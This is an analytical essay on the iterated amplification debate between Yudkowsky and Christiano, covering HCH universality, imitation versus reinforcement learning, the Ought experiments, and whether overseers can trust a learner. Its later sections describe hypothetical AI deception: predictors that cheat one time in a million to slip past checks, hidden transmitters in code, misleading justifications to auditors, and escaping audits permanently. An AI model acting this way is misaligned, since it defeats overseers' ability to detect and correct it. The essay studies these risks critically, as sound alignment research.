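In question 2.2.2 of *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu asks why the HCH of a simple question-answering assistant should be capable of arbitrarily complex thought, and answers that all difficult insights come from chains of smaller, easier ones. A reasoner is *universal* if it can carry out any computation by reflecting for long enough, and Zhu thinks such a reasoner can eventually realise arbitrarily complex things. Zhu says Christiano thinks that chimpanzees fall below this universality threshold and that most humans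 past some level of intelligence are above it.

To make this plausible, Zhu imagines a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic and wants to prove Fermat's last theorem. (The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.) Zhu asks the reader to accept four things:

1. A person with an IQ of 180 who starts with only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years.
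2. A person with an IQ of 160 could do in 100 years what the IQ 180 person does in one.
3. A person with an IQ of 140 could do in 100 years what the IQ 160 person does in one.
4. A person with an IQ of 120 could do in 100 years what the IQ 140 person does in one.

The time needed is then

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

Zhu is right that nobody has good intuitions about what a person could do in two billion years, and the calculation is useful for anyone who at first finds the conclusion absurd. But each factor of 100 assumes that more time can make up for less intelligence, and Yudkowsky's objection amounts to denying that it always can. If the proof contains a single idea that a person with an IQ of 140 can't grasp however long they try, the factor at that step is infinite. The argument would work equally well with a factor of 10,000 or a million, because HCH can be as large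 as you like, but the factor has to be finite. Zhu's only support for that is the claim that big insights are made of small ones.

Zhu's definition of universality, the ability to implement any Turing machine, doesn't help either. Workers with that ability could run a theorem-proving program by hand, but Yudkowsky's question rules out that method.

Zhu also needs to assume that reading a predecessor's notes is as good as remembering, which is much of what Yudkowsky was disputing. The person in Zhu's calculation has one life of two billion years, learns calculus in the first few centuries and still knows it for the rest, whereas Yudkowsky's workers start every day with arithmetic. Two billion years is about 730 billion working days, and at Zhu's conversion rate, workers with an IQ of 90 would need a thousand times as many. An idealised tree can supply them, but none of these workers ever gets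 past algebra, and their notes are useful only if a newcomer can absorb them by the end of the day.

Elsewhere in the FAQ, Zhu describes how the work might be divided. One copy makes partial progress on a mathematical problem and passes it to the next. The copies list possible angles of attack, try each, and repeat the process on any smaller problem that results. To find the angles, they look at features of the problem and check whether they have solved anything similar. Mathematicians work in much this way, but they already know which features matter.

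### Ants and shared memory

Zhu's question about designing a rocket without calculus (2.2.5) comes closest to Yudkowsky's challenge. Zhu thinks the task would be difficult for a weak HCH, which has no shared memory, so everything the group has learned has to fit into a question or answer that one worker can read. In a strong HCH, workers could keep a half-finished theory of rocket flight in the shared memory and each add a line to it, over thousands of working lives.

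Shared memory removes the limit on ability. Zhu points out that a strong HCH can implement any Turing machine. The memory serves as the tape, and the workers read and write symbols on it. But Zhu's ant-like workers don't understand what they are building, and Yudkowsky's condition rules out that arrangement. Zhu raises the condition later, among the agenda's open problems.

Zhu is quite open about the weak points. After the comparison with ants, Zhu admits to being "still somewhat confused" about the details and asks for a more fleshed-out version. Zhu is also confused about how an HCH relates to the trained models and about what those models will be able to do. On tasks that people do without knowing how, such as translating a sentence, Zhu recalls Christiano saying roughly that at some point you probably have to rely on a brute statistical regularity without breaking it down further. This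 is a real concession, since much expert thinking may be like translation. But both admissions of confusion are in brackets, after answers that sound fairly confident.

### How Cotra and Shah put it

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra sets the condition that some experts can reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating. This condition depends on such a threshold. A person above it could, with enough help, eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. One reader called this a very interesting assumption and asked whether anyone had researched it.

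Cotra states the premise more plainly than Zhu does, which makes it easier for a critic to see what to attack. But she starts with experts and sets no limit on how long anyone may work, so her version lacks the two features that make Yudkowsky's example hard. Her main illustration is that chief executives produce far more per day than they could alone because they can delegate to a large team. That team includes engineers who spent years learning things the chief executive doesn't know, rather than starting from arithmetic that morning. Companies are good evidence that delegation multiplies output, but weaker evidence that it lets a group solve problems too deep for any of its members.

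She also holds the scheme to a higher standard than Christiano did. William Saunders wrote in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that Christiano aimed only for an agent as capable as some known, unaligned machine learning algorithm. If so, the group only has to keep up with ordinary machine learning, not pass a threshold beyond which everything is possible. Keeping up could still be difficult if ordinary learning picks up intuitions that nobody can divide into steps.

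Shah presents the objection in the *Alignment Newsletter* as being that it is unclear whether a collection of agents could reach arbitrary levels of capability, "even with high bandwidth oversight". That phrase comes from Saunders's post and does not appear in Yudkowsky's critique. The post distinguishes two kinds of overseer, who is also the person doing each piece of the work. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day and can look at as much of the material as that time allows. A *low-bandwidth overseer* can look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set and has to pass along anything larger unread.

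The low-bandwidth version severely restricts the inputs each human overseer can receive. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. The smaller figure is the number of two-word phrases you can make from a vocabulary of 10,000. The limit is a security measure. A misleading argument or blackmail might corrupt one overseer, who could then pass it to the others, and a small set of inputs is easier to check for such threats. Saunders pointed out that somebody could also write down in advance what the human would do with each input and replace the human with the list. He thought Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version the most likely to work, and working through it made him more nervous about the whole approach.

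So Yudkowsky's worker, who can read all day, is a generous case, and Shah's "even with" is accurate, because if the high-bandwidth version fails, the low-bandwidth version fails too. Shah (2018) had summarised Saunders's post a month earlier in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, and said it seemed much less clear that low-bandwidth overseers could reach high capability. Regular subscribers could therefore follow the phrase, but readers who saw only Shah's summary of the critique would have struggled to.

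Shah's example is less satisfactory. He asks how agents "with an understanding of arithmetic" could invent Hessian-free optimisation, but leaves out the one-day limit and the ban on blindly running a program. Without those conditions, the agents could simply learn calculus first, as the method's inventors did. These omissions weaken the objection a lot, although he keeps its most memorable detail.

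He fairly reports Christiano's reply that this is an empirical disagreement which experiments will hopefully resolve. He himself thought many important tasks probably can't be divided easily, but he called this a weak intuition and was optimistic that experiments could settle it.

### What the experiments found

To test Yudkowsky's claim directly, you would need to give workers a task that depends on a concept they lack and can't learn in the time they have, and make sure they weren't just following somebody else's program. Ought, the non-profit that Cotra and Zhu both mentioned, ran experiments that tested parts of this.

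*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ought had programmers work on problems in relay from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both some mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four.

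The teams had very little time, so this result may not count much against Christiano. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, and they expected the relay to be substantially slower. They also made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber later said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question.

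One player sometimes spent a whole ten-minute turn reading a ten-page document, but found that a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, fitted into a turn without any need to understand the full problem. The longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, failed at least partly because a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end. These results support the commenters' worry about catching up. They provide little evidence about Hessian-free optimisation, because the players could already program and nobody had to invent an unfamiliar concept.

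In the comments on the MIRI critique, one of the people working on the scheme predicted that good demonstrations of people dividing up such tasks, without acting as human transistors, would arrive within one or two years. Two years later, someone asked whether they had. The reply was "I think not", and it explained that progress on easier questions was reasonable but much slower than hoped.

Ought (2020) also ran an experiment on checking arguments. For each argument, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. If the judges found any step unlikely, the whole claim counted as false. Ought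 collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Judges were right 55% of the time when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also had quotations, and 69% when the argument included subclaims. With subclaims, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and with other cut-offs the accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. The judges also disagreed with each other a lot.

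One of their mistakes is close to what worries Yudkowsky. The judges accepted an argument for the false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer had emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. No single quotation could expose the gap, because the problem was something missing.

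Still, this experiment only resembles a test of his claim, because an expert who had read the whole review built each argument and the judges just checked it. The experiment is therefore more relevant to whether limited people can supervise an AI's reasoning than to whether they can invent anything. Ought hoped that larger trees would do better and would eventually let novices check experts. The only comment on Evans's post announcing the results is from a reader asking what happened and what that implies for alignment schemes of this kind.

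Groups of AI agents can now produce new mathematics. *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) describes a person running a team of them on the second autocorrelation inequality, an open problem where the goal is to find a function that scores as high as possible on a fixed formula. The agents ran optimisation experiments, evaluated the results and tried again. Within a few days they had a stronger bound than those from AlphaEvolve, Google's system for this kind of search, and many later papers.

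This looks a lot like amplification, and it shows that a person with a team of AI helpers can reach results that earlier researchers missed. But the agents had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training, including calculus, so they are very unlike workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic. They could also use a formula to check whether they were improving, as AlphaGo Zero can use the rules of Go. A fairer trial would use a model trained on text with no calculus in it, give each copy a short working life, and see how far the group gets. In 2018 Christiano ruled out the Hessian-free experiment because machine learning couldn't develop new algorithms, but that reason no longer holds.

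## Whether imitating people avoids the dangers of reinforcement learning

Yudkowsky found imitation a very promising part of Christiano's scheme. In the critique that MIRI published, he wrote that an AI that imitated a person exactly would be exactly as aligned as that person. The usual alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. An exact copy would inherit the person's good intentions, unlike an AI that learns to maximise the person's approval, and Yudkowsky gave this as the reason he was still excited about Christiano's thinking. But he objected that nobody could make a good enough copy.

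### The Rubik's Cube program

He illustrates the danger of reinforcement learning with what he calls the *X-and-only-X problem*. Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube (X). X is easy to reward, because they can run each program, check that the cube is solved, and count the moves. But a program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals (Y), and it would pass the test just as well as a program that does only X. The developers want a program made only for X, but they can't write a simple score for that, because there are too many possible Ys and some are very hard to spot.

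This gives careless developers an advantage, because they can plug in the test for X and start training, while careful ones have to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky didn't think the problem was insoluble, but he counted it among a group of extra difficulties that would very plausibly add two years to a project.

Christiano described the problem slightly differently. He said that reinforcement learning optimises the agent only for X, but is liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y, so the agent's actions end up serving both. This correction is helpful because it shows that an agent can come to optimise for Y without anyone asking it to.

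Exact imitation would avoid the problem altogether. If a programmer would never hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, an exact imitation wouldn't either, and nobody would need to list forbidden behaviors.

### How a copy can be inexact

Yudkowsky said it wasn't obvious to him how quickly this protection disappears as the copy gets worse, and that it depends on how the copy is inexact. He considered three possibilities.

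Developers could write the person's output and the copy's output as two lists of numbers and keep the distance between them small. Yudkowsky expected this to fail "pretty damn fast" if something clever was choosing the differences. For example, a program of 10,000 lines with a transmitter hidden in five of them would be very close to the same program without it, because the distance depends on how much has changed, regardless of what the change does.

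A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber" would be much safer. Yudkowsky thought this would give a pretty good guarantee against hidden phone signals, presumably because a slightly less intelligent Christiano still wouldn't want to send any. But the developers would have to know for sure that the lost IQ points were the only difference.

Finally, the copy might pass a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from the person. Yudkowsky thought passing the test gave no protection against any Y that a human can't detect. For the same reason, he didn't think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its output for anything obviously bad.

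The kind of error therefore matters more than the amount, because a single difference from the person could make a copy dangerous, while thousands of innocent mistakes might not.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, later proved a result about inexact copies that deals with events instead of outputs. Their imitator starts with no information about the person it copies. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. For example, if it estimates that the person would turn left at least 60% of the time and right at least 30%, it turns left 60% of the time, turns right 30%, and asks in the remaining 10%. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge is limited. The requests for help also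 quickly become rare.

This is roughly the kind of guarantee Yudkowsky wanted, since it covers disasters nobody has thought to list. But it applies to an idealised Bayesian learner, which tracks many hypotheses about the person and weighs them by the evidence. Christiano planned to train neural networks, and the proof doesn't show that those would behave the same way.

### Why exact imitation is so hard

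Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. In one of his examples, building a program that could beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. The second program has to find the move Shusaku would have played, even if that move is a mistake, rather than any strong move. A person is also much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because doing so takes the calculator's abilities as well as the person's own.

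An AI that passed a very demanding Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any human. Developers would then need a superintelligence, which they would have no reason to trust, before they could begin a scheme for making superintelligence safe. They could use a weaker AI to make a cruder copy, but Yudkowsky worried that they would have to lower the standard so far that whatever they were copying wasn't very intelligent, wasn't human, or wasn't known to be aligned.

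Christiano replied that he completely agreed. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible, and planned instead to address the X-and-only-X problem with a smarter overseer that had some insight into the AI's reasoning, and with methods for finding situations where the AI is likely to behave badly. With those in place, he was willing to accept imitations that "mess up all over the place", as long as they weren't optimising for anything harmful. Such imitations resemble the slightly duller Christiano, except that the developers would rely on oversight to confirm that the errors were harmless.

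He had already argued against exact imitation in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment. The main attraction of a "copycat" AI, he wrote, is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. To show what goes wrong, he described a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

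Suppose training rewards the robot for doing the same thing as the person. Stacking the blocks slowly never earns the reward, because the person never does that, but knocking them over earns it 5% of the time. The robot's best available imitation is therefore to knock the blocks over every time, even though the person wants it to stack them slowly. Christiano concluded that once imitation is inexact, developers have no guarantee that the AI will do only what they would do, and that they shouldn't even want one.

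The robot fails simply because its abilities differ from the person's. In one respect this is a worse problem for imitation than Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on a clever adversary. It also means the two men already agreed that exact imitation couldn't make the scheme safe, but disagreed about how hard it would be to find something else that could.

### Cotra's narrow methods

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra arranges training methods along a range from broad to narrow. At the broad end, the AI gets an occasional reward for how satisfied people are with the eventual results, or it tries to work out their deepest long-term values from their behaviour. At the narrow end are three methods:

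- imitation learning, in which the AI copies what an expert does;
- narrow inverse reinforcement learning, in which it works out the expert's immediate aims and pursues those;
- narrow reinforcement learning, in which people reward each choice according to how reasonable it looks to them.

She says the narrow methods greatly reduce the risk of misalignment but don't eliminate it, and that imitation is generally the safest of them. Distillation is supposed to use these narrow methods.

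The range is a good way to explain why anyone would want the scheme, but it hides the distinction that matters most to Yudkowsky, which is between exact imitation and *all* training that rewards approval. Cotra's narrow reinforcement learning rewards approval of single choices, so it has its own X-and-only-X problem, where X is "looks reasonable to the person judging". One reader asked whether such an AI might create situations that make some action look especially reasonable, like a villain who arranges a public threat in order to defeat it. The reply was that it could, depending on how far ahead the AI plans and how the rewards are calculated. Another reader thought the scheme was safe if each new model imitated the amplified group but unsafe if the group rewarded the model, and asked for separate names for the two designs.

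Even her description of imitation is less reassuring than it looks. She writes of training the AI to "exactly mimic" an expert, for example by having it fool a second model that tries to tell the two apart. Like the Turing test, this method rules out only differences that the judge, here the second model, can detect.

She also assumes that the first assistant, A₀, can become nearly as capable as a human through imitation. One of her general conditions requires an AI that "behaves as H would have behaved", without losing important aspects of what H values. Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong commenter, read this literally and told Christiano that it seemed to require something close to mind uploading, which means copying a particular person's mind into a computer. If developers could do that, they could run a trusted team of uploads at high speed, have them stop other AIs from arising, and let them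 work out what to do next, so they would hardly need the later rounds of the scheme.

Christiano rejected this reading. He said the scheme needed only a model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps with some imitation, rather than anything like uploading, and that people could already train such a model. He said the first assistant did not have to be human-level either, and he expected it to be better than people at some things and worse at others, like existing AI. When Slepnev quoted Cotra's condition, Christiano agreed that the wording was wrong or sloppy, and explained that H was meant as a rough upper limit on the AI's intelligence. In her defence, he added that people often say an imitator does "what the expert would do" without meaning that it is perfect.

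Slepnev still thought an AI that kept everything important about a person's values would have to be human-like, because those values are so complicated. Christiano answered that the AI would only be trying to give the operator what the operator wants, and wouldn't contain most of H's values directly. But he called the paragraph problematic and said he would probably correct it.

The commenter who later found the text uncorrected objected to both the condition and the "nearly human-level" sentence about A₀. The condition is the more serious mistake. Cotra clearly presents the sentence as an assumption for her example, and Christiano thought the body of her post was mostly fine. But she lists the condition as something the scheme needs to work, and it requires something very close to the exact imitation that Christiano had given up. A reader who then came across Yudkowsky's argument about Shusaku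 would have thought it refuted the whole proposal.

### Zhu's correction

Questions 1.2.2 and 1.2.3 of Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* correct this by describing the mix of training methods in more detail. Developers train the new model both to predict what the amplified group would do and to earn rewards that the group helps set. They also try to make the model robust, for instance by using "red teams" to invent situations in which it would have an incentive to work against its operators.

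The next question in the FAQ is about the small details that imitation might lose. Losing a lot of them could be tolerable for one round but not for 100. If each round kept 99% of whatever matters, for example, 100 rounds would keep only about 37%. Zhu agrees, but warns that it is a misconception to think the model is trained only by imitation. Developers also reward the model for approved behaviour, question it about its reasoning and punish subversive thoughts.

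Zhu also starts from a different first system than Cotra, whose A₀ does everything a human assistant does. Zhu imagines a program trained on Wikipedia that answers questions, something like a much better version of the website Wolfram|Alpha, which is clearly not an upload. Developers would restrict the program so that it couldn't do anything dangerous without the overseer noticing. Zhu recommends Cotra's post as an introduction, so many people presumably read her version first and then had to set part of it aside to understand Zhu's.

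The correction is accurate, but Zhu doesn't mention that it brings back the X-and-only-X problem, a name that appears nowhere in the FAQ. Yudkowsky liked imitation because it avoided rewarding an AI for approval, and Zhu now says that most of the safety comes from rewarding an AI for approval. Zhu answers a question about accidental loss of detail, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about hidden additions. Zhu's later remark that wrong details hardly matter as long as the AI avoids major catastrophes is a fair answer to the worry about lost detail, but it doesn't address hidden additions, such as a transmitter in a program that otherwise works perfectly.

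A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post gave a better defence of this version. The commenter took X to mean being a competent assistant that avoids catastrophes, accepts correction and does only what its overseer would approve of. People wouldn't approve of hidden phone signals, so an AI that had X would try hard not to send any. The commenter admitted that most of the difficulty then lies in training an AI to have X and not something that resembles it. This is still the X-and-only-X problem, but developers would have to solve it only for the assistant, not again for every program it writes.

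### Shah's "any imperfection"

In the third item of the summary, Shah reports that exact imitation would avoid the problems of reinforcement learning but is harder to create than superintelligence. Shah adds that with "any imperfection in your imitation", those problems very quickly return.

Shah's version is accurate about the difficulty, but it overstates the objection by treating every imperfection as dangerous. Yudkowsky had said that the danger depends on the imperfection, and had described a copy, the slightly duller Christiano, that would keep most of the protection. Shah's version also makes the objection easier to dismiss, because a single harmless imperfection would refute it. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, another LessWrong post, described the same passage as being about "the safety implications of deviations from perfect imitation". That description is no longer than Shah's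 and leaves open which deviations are dangerous.

Shah also never names the X-and-only-X problem. He refers only to "the problems of RL", so a newcomer would have to guess what those are. Many would probably think of an AI that finds a silly way to score points, which people can usually see once it happens. In the Rubik's Cube example, a human check isn't enough because nobody sees the harm.

Shah describes Christiano's reply well. He says that Christiano isn't aiming for exact imitation and names the two methods Christiano hopes to use instead. He leaves out that Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about the difficulty and admits that both methods are hard problems. But Shah's readers, unlike Cotra's, would at least know that the scheme didn't depend on exact imitation.

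### Language models as imitators

Language models have since made the question less hypothetical, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives a new version of the pocket calculator argument. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who wrote "3763, 53, 71" only had to pick 53 and 71 and multiply them, but a model that has to predict what follows 3763 must find its factors. Predicting people can therefore take more intelligence than being a person, and Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if a system trained on this harder and different task ended up thinking like a human.

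One commenter accepted that the training task is prediction, but objected that this doesn't settle what kind of thing the trained model is. Another defended the claim that the task is harder than being a human by arguing that it is possible to do better than a human at practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. In that sense the claim is right, and a model trained on human text isn't necessarily limited to human ability. But the first commenter's objection is also good, because the difficulty of the task is weak evidence about a model's reasoning or goals.

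Yudkowsky and Nate Soares addressed motives more directly in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She doesn't get drunk, and if she did, her predictions would get worse. In the same way, they argue, an AI trained only on the kindest things people have ever written might express beautiful sentiments, but the kindness "wouldn't be real".

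This is a change of emphasis from 2018, when Yudkowsky focused on outward behaviour. He argued that if the copy behaves exactly as the person would in every situation, it matters little for safety whether its kindness is real, because an actress who never leaves her role does nothing the character wouldn't do. The two positions are consistent only because he doesn't expect today's training to produce such an exact copy.

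By contrast, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause extinction. They reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including one from Christiano in 2016 and one from Yudkowsky in 2023. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator develops aims of its own, so the disagreement is mainly about what training produces inside the model.

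Cotra's other premise, that imitation keeps an AI near human ability, was common in 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the month her post reappeared, also says that a good enough imitator of an aligned human should be aligned but can only perform as well as its source. The premise now looks doubtful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on nearly everything people have written, so a model can combine knowledge that no single person has, work faster, and use tools. This makes imitation more useful but less safe, because the "range of known human behavior" on which Cotra relied is much wider than one careful assistant's.

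Developers now train a model to predict human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which is closer to Zhu's mixture than to Cotra's example. They also commonly penalise the model for moving too far from the original predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty is unreliable if the predictor is only an uncertain model of a trusted person.

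The less likely an action is under the predictor, the larger the penalty for taking it. Suppose the trusted person would never take some harmful action, but the predictor is uncertain and assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model that always takes the action then incurs a penalty of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which a large enough reward can outweigh. If the predictor matched the person exactly, it would assign the action a probability of zero, and the penalty would be infinite.

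## Whether the learning system can be trusted while it is trained

An exact imitation of a good person might be safe, but another system has to learn to produce it. Yudkowsky thought developers would have to trust that system before they had a way to make it trustworthy.

In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky starts by arguing that to find a perfect imitation of a person, the learner must be able to consider candidates as complicated as a human brain. He thought that imitating even people with an IQ of 90, for one day each, would take an AI clever enough to "slip all kinds of shenanigans past you". In later rounds the AI has to imitate an amplified group, which is harder still.

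If developers have a way to make a very powerful AI carry out the imitation faithfully, they could use the same method on whatever task they care about and wouldn't need iterated amplification. If they have no such method, the scheme begins with an extremely dangerous AI that they hope will build a safe one. Yudkowsky thought they would have to keep the dangerous AI in strict isolation and couldn't even let it choose which questions to ask people, presumably because it could use the questions to manipulate them.

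The objection assumes the learner might have aims of its own. In a 2017 Facebook conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on more genes, and it produced people, who have their own goals and often use contraception. He expected something similar to happen inside any learner powerful enough to predict complicated human judgments.

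Christiano called Yudkowsky's account of their disagreement mostly correct, and agreed that an arbitrarily powerful black box would kill the people who dealt with it. He was optimistic because nobody has to start with one. Before people try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the gap between the smartest AI they can trust and the one they are training stays small. The first round needs only a subhuman AI like those that already existed, and he thought anyone who objected to this step should be able to name something such systems couldn't do. Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would answer that any learner powerful enough to produce even a dim but aligned AI would also be powerful enough to develop hidden aims.

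If Christiano is right about the small gaps, the scheme isn't circular, because each overseer only has to check an AI slightly more capable than the last one. But the checks have to work in every round, since a problem that one overseer misses could become part of the next overseer.

### Fourteen million samples

Yudkowsky had asked how anyone could possibly get faithful imitations out of systems they didn't trust. One of Christiano's suggestions, as Yudkowsky understood it, was to make many of them compete:

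1. Train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one has the simple goal of predicting people faithfully.
2. Compare their predictions and find the cases where they disagree.
3. In those cases, check what a real person does.
4. Drop the predictors that do badly, and keep checking in case one of the others behaves well for a while and then starts to cheat.

Training a million systems instead of one already takes a million times as much computation, but Yudkowsky also worried about the number of checks. Suppose the amplified group sends 10¹⁵ messages, and a hostile predictor can corrupt the result by attacking 10⁹ of them. For each message it attacks, it assigns a probability of one in a million to a fake it has chosen. On average, about 1,000 fakes would get through.

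The hostile predictor has to take that probability away from the messages a person might really send. So each time developers check one of the attacked messages against a real person, it turns out to have given the true message only 0.999999 times the probability that an honest predictor gave it. After a million checks, the odds that it is honest have changed by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

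This is very weak evidence. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the hostile predictor, developers need about 6.9 million checks (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9), which Yudkowsky rounds to 7 million.

He then doubles the number of checks from 7 million to 14 million because the predictors could gamble. If a million forecasters each bet everything on some sequence of ten coin flips, about 1,000 of them will get all ten right by luck. Each will then look 1,024 times better than a forecaster who honestly said 50% every time. A group of hostile predictors could use the same trick to give some members a lead of 1,000 to 1. Developers need another factor of 1,000 to cancel that lead, which takes the additional 7 million checks.

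The one in a million here is the chance of a fake in each attacked message. The argument is easy to misread because the share of messages under attack, 10⁹ out of 10¹⁵, is also one in a million. The calculation works only if every check falls on an attacked message, so the developers first look for disagreements. If they picked messages at random, only one check in a million would fall on an attacked message, and they would need about a million times as many checks.

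Yudkowsky thought, though he wasn't sure, that developers would need 14 million checks for each bad predictor. Each check takes a person a day, so 14 million would take one person about 38,000 years. If nearly all of the million predictors were bad, the checks would take about 14 trillion days, or almost five years of work for everyone alive. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano had been fairly relaxed about the 14 million figure and had pictured a gigantic government project that could afford millions of samples. Yudkowsky replied that the project would also need millions of people who were smart and well-meaning enough to imitate.

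He also saw a problem with comparing the predictors. Even short text messages have too many possible versions for a predictor to list a probability for each, and he didn't see how to compare complete lists without an impossibly powerful computer, though he said he might be missing a mathematical trick. Part of the problem is easy to solve, because a language model can calculate the probability of any particular message one piece at a time, without listing the alternatives. It is still hard to find the few messages where two predictors differ by one part in a million.

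Christiano's best guess was that developers could manage with a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor. He called this a tricky maths problem, but much less scary than the others. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, but thought it could be reduced, for example by representing the many predictors inside one model. More importantly, he had offered the competing predictors as one of three approaches and had since become quite pessimistic about them, partly because a million predictors might not be enough.

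So the calculation counts against a method that Christiano no longer relied on. It still illustrates how hard it is to catch rare cheating from outputs alone, because a predictor that cheats one time in a million looks almost exactly like an honest one. By then he preferred methods that examine how the AI reaches its outputs or search for situations in which it would cheat.

### Questions, audits and punishment

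Christiano calls the first of these problems *informed oversight*. The overseer should be able to tell when an AI has chosen an action partly for some harmful effect. The smarter overseer he was counting on might manage this if, for instance, the AI shared part of its network with a second system that generates explanations. An overseer who could see only the finished program might miss the five lines that hide a transmitter, but one with such access could find out why the AI wrote them. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if someone proved informed oversight impossible, he would "be largely convinced that I'm doomed".

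In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu compares the idea to a meticulous boss questioning an employee about a report. Developers train the AI to explain why it did something in as much detail as the overseer wants, rewarding clear answers and punishing unclear ones. They also do random, very thorough checks of its justifications, and punish it severely if any seem subversive. Human operators do some of this, but AI assistants from the previous round do most of it.

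Zhu then says that nothing guarantees the answers will match the AI's real thinking, but that honesty is probably the easiest way to earn the reward. If an employee lies about how he reached his conclusions, his story won't check out, and if a company lies about its spending, the numbers won't add up.

The new AI might also be clever enough to fool its auditors. Zhu answers that it is stronger than a single copy of the old AI but much weaker than the amplified group that audits it. Full audits take a lot of resources, so the group carries them out rarely and makes the punishment extreme. Zhu compares this to tax evasion, saying that even someone 99% confident of getting away with it wouldn't try if the government tortured and murdered the families of those it caught.

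The arithmetic is simple. Let G be what the AI gains from getting away with subversion, L what it loses if the auditors catch it, and p the chance that they do. Subversion is a bad bet if

pL > (1 − p)G, or L/G > (1 − p)/p.

With p at 1%, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. That seems achievable, since developers can choose the penalty.

But p is the chance that an audit takes place multiplied by the chance that the auditors recognise subversion when they look at it. If they audit 1% of actions and always recognise it, the factor is 99. If they recognise it only 1% of the time, p falls to one in 10,000 and the factor rises to 9,999. If they can't recognise it at all, no penalty is large enough, even if they audit every action. Zhu's argument assumes that the auditors can recognise subversion, but Yudkowsky's objection is that an AI smart enough to imitate people could hide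 things its overseers wouldn't recognise.

Asked whether the AI might learn to give innocent-looking justifications for harmful actions, Zhu openly answers that "by assumption" the auditors are thorough enough to catch subversive thinking. Zhu also says that getting comprehensible descriptions of an AI's thinking is a major open problem, and the one Christiano was working on most. A commenter under the FAQ asked how overseers who need an explanation to understand what the AI is doing could judge whether the explanation is correct. A possible answer is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a jigsaw puzzle, but nobody had shown that this is true of an AI's reasons.

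The tax example is also misleading about how punishment works. A taxpayer knows about the penalty and fears it in advance. Training punishes an AI by adjusting it after the auditors catch it attempting subversion, so an AI that never attempts subversion during training is never adjusted in this way. It might avoid subversion because it understands the audit, as Zhu hopes, but then it is obeying because it fears being caught. If it later found a chance to escape its auditors permanently, G could be enormous and L would be zero.

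Audits also can't stop an AI from leading people astray by accident. Zhu imagines an assistant that persuades its operator to become a suicide bomber while thinking only in ways the operator approves of. Zhu calls this problem potentially severe but doesn't think it defeats the scheme, because a very smart human assistant could do the same and Christiano wasn't trying to prevent that kind of failure. The auditors may also be vulnerable to persuasion. In *Prize for probable problems*, a contest in which Christiano paid for criticisms of his approach, a commenter won $3,000 for arguing that protecting amplified groups from corrupting inputs would be harder than people might think.

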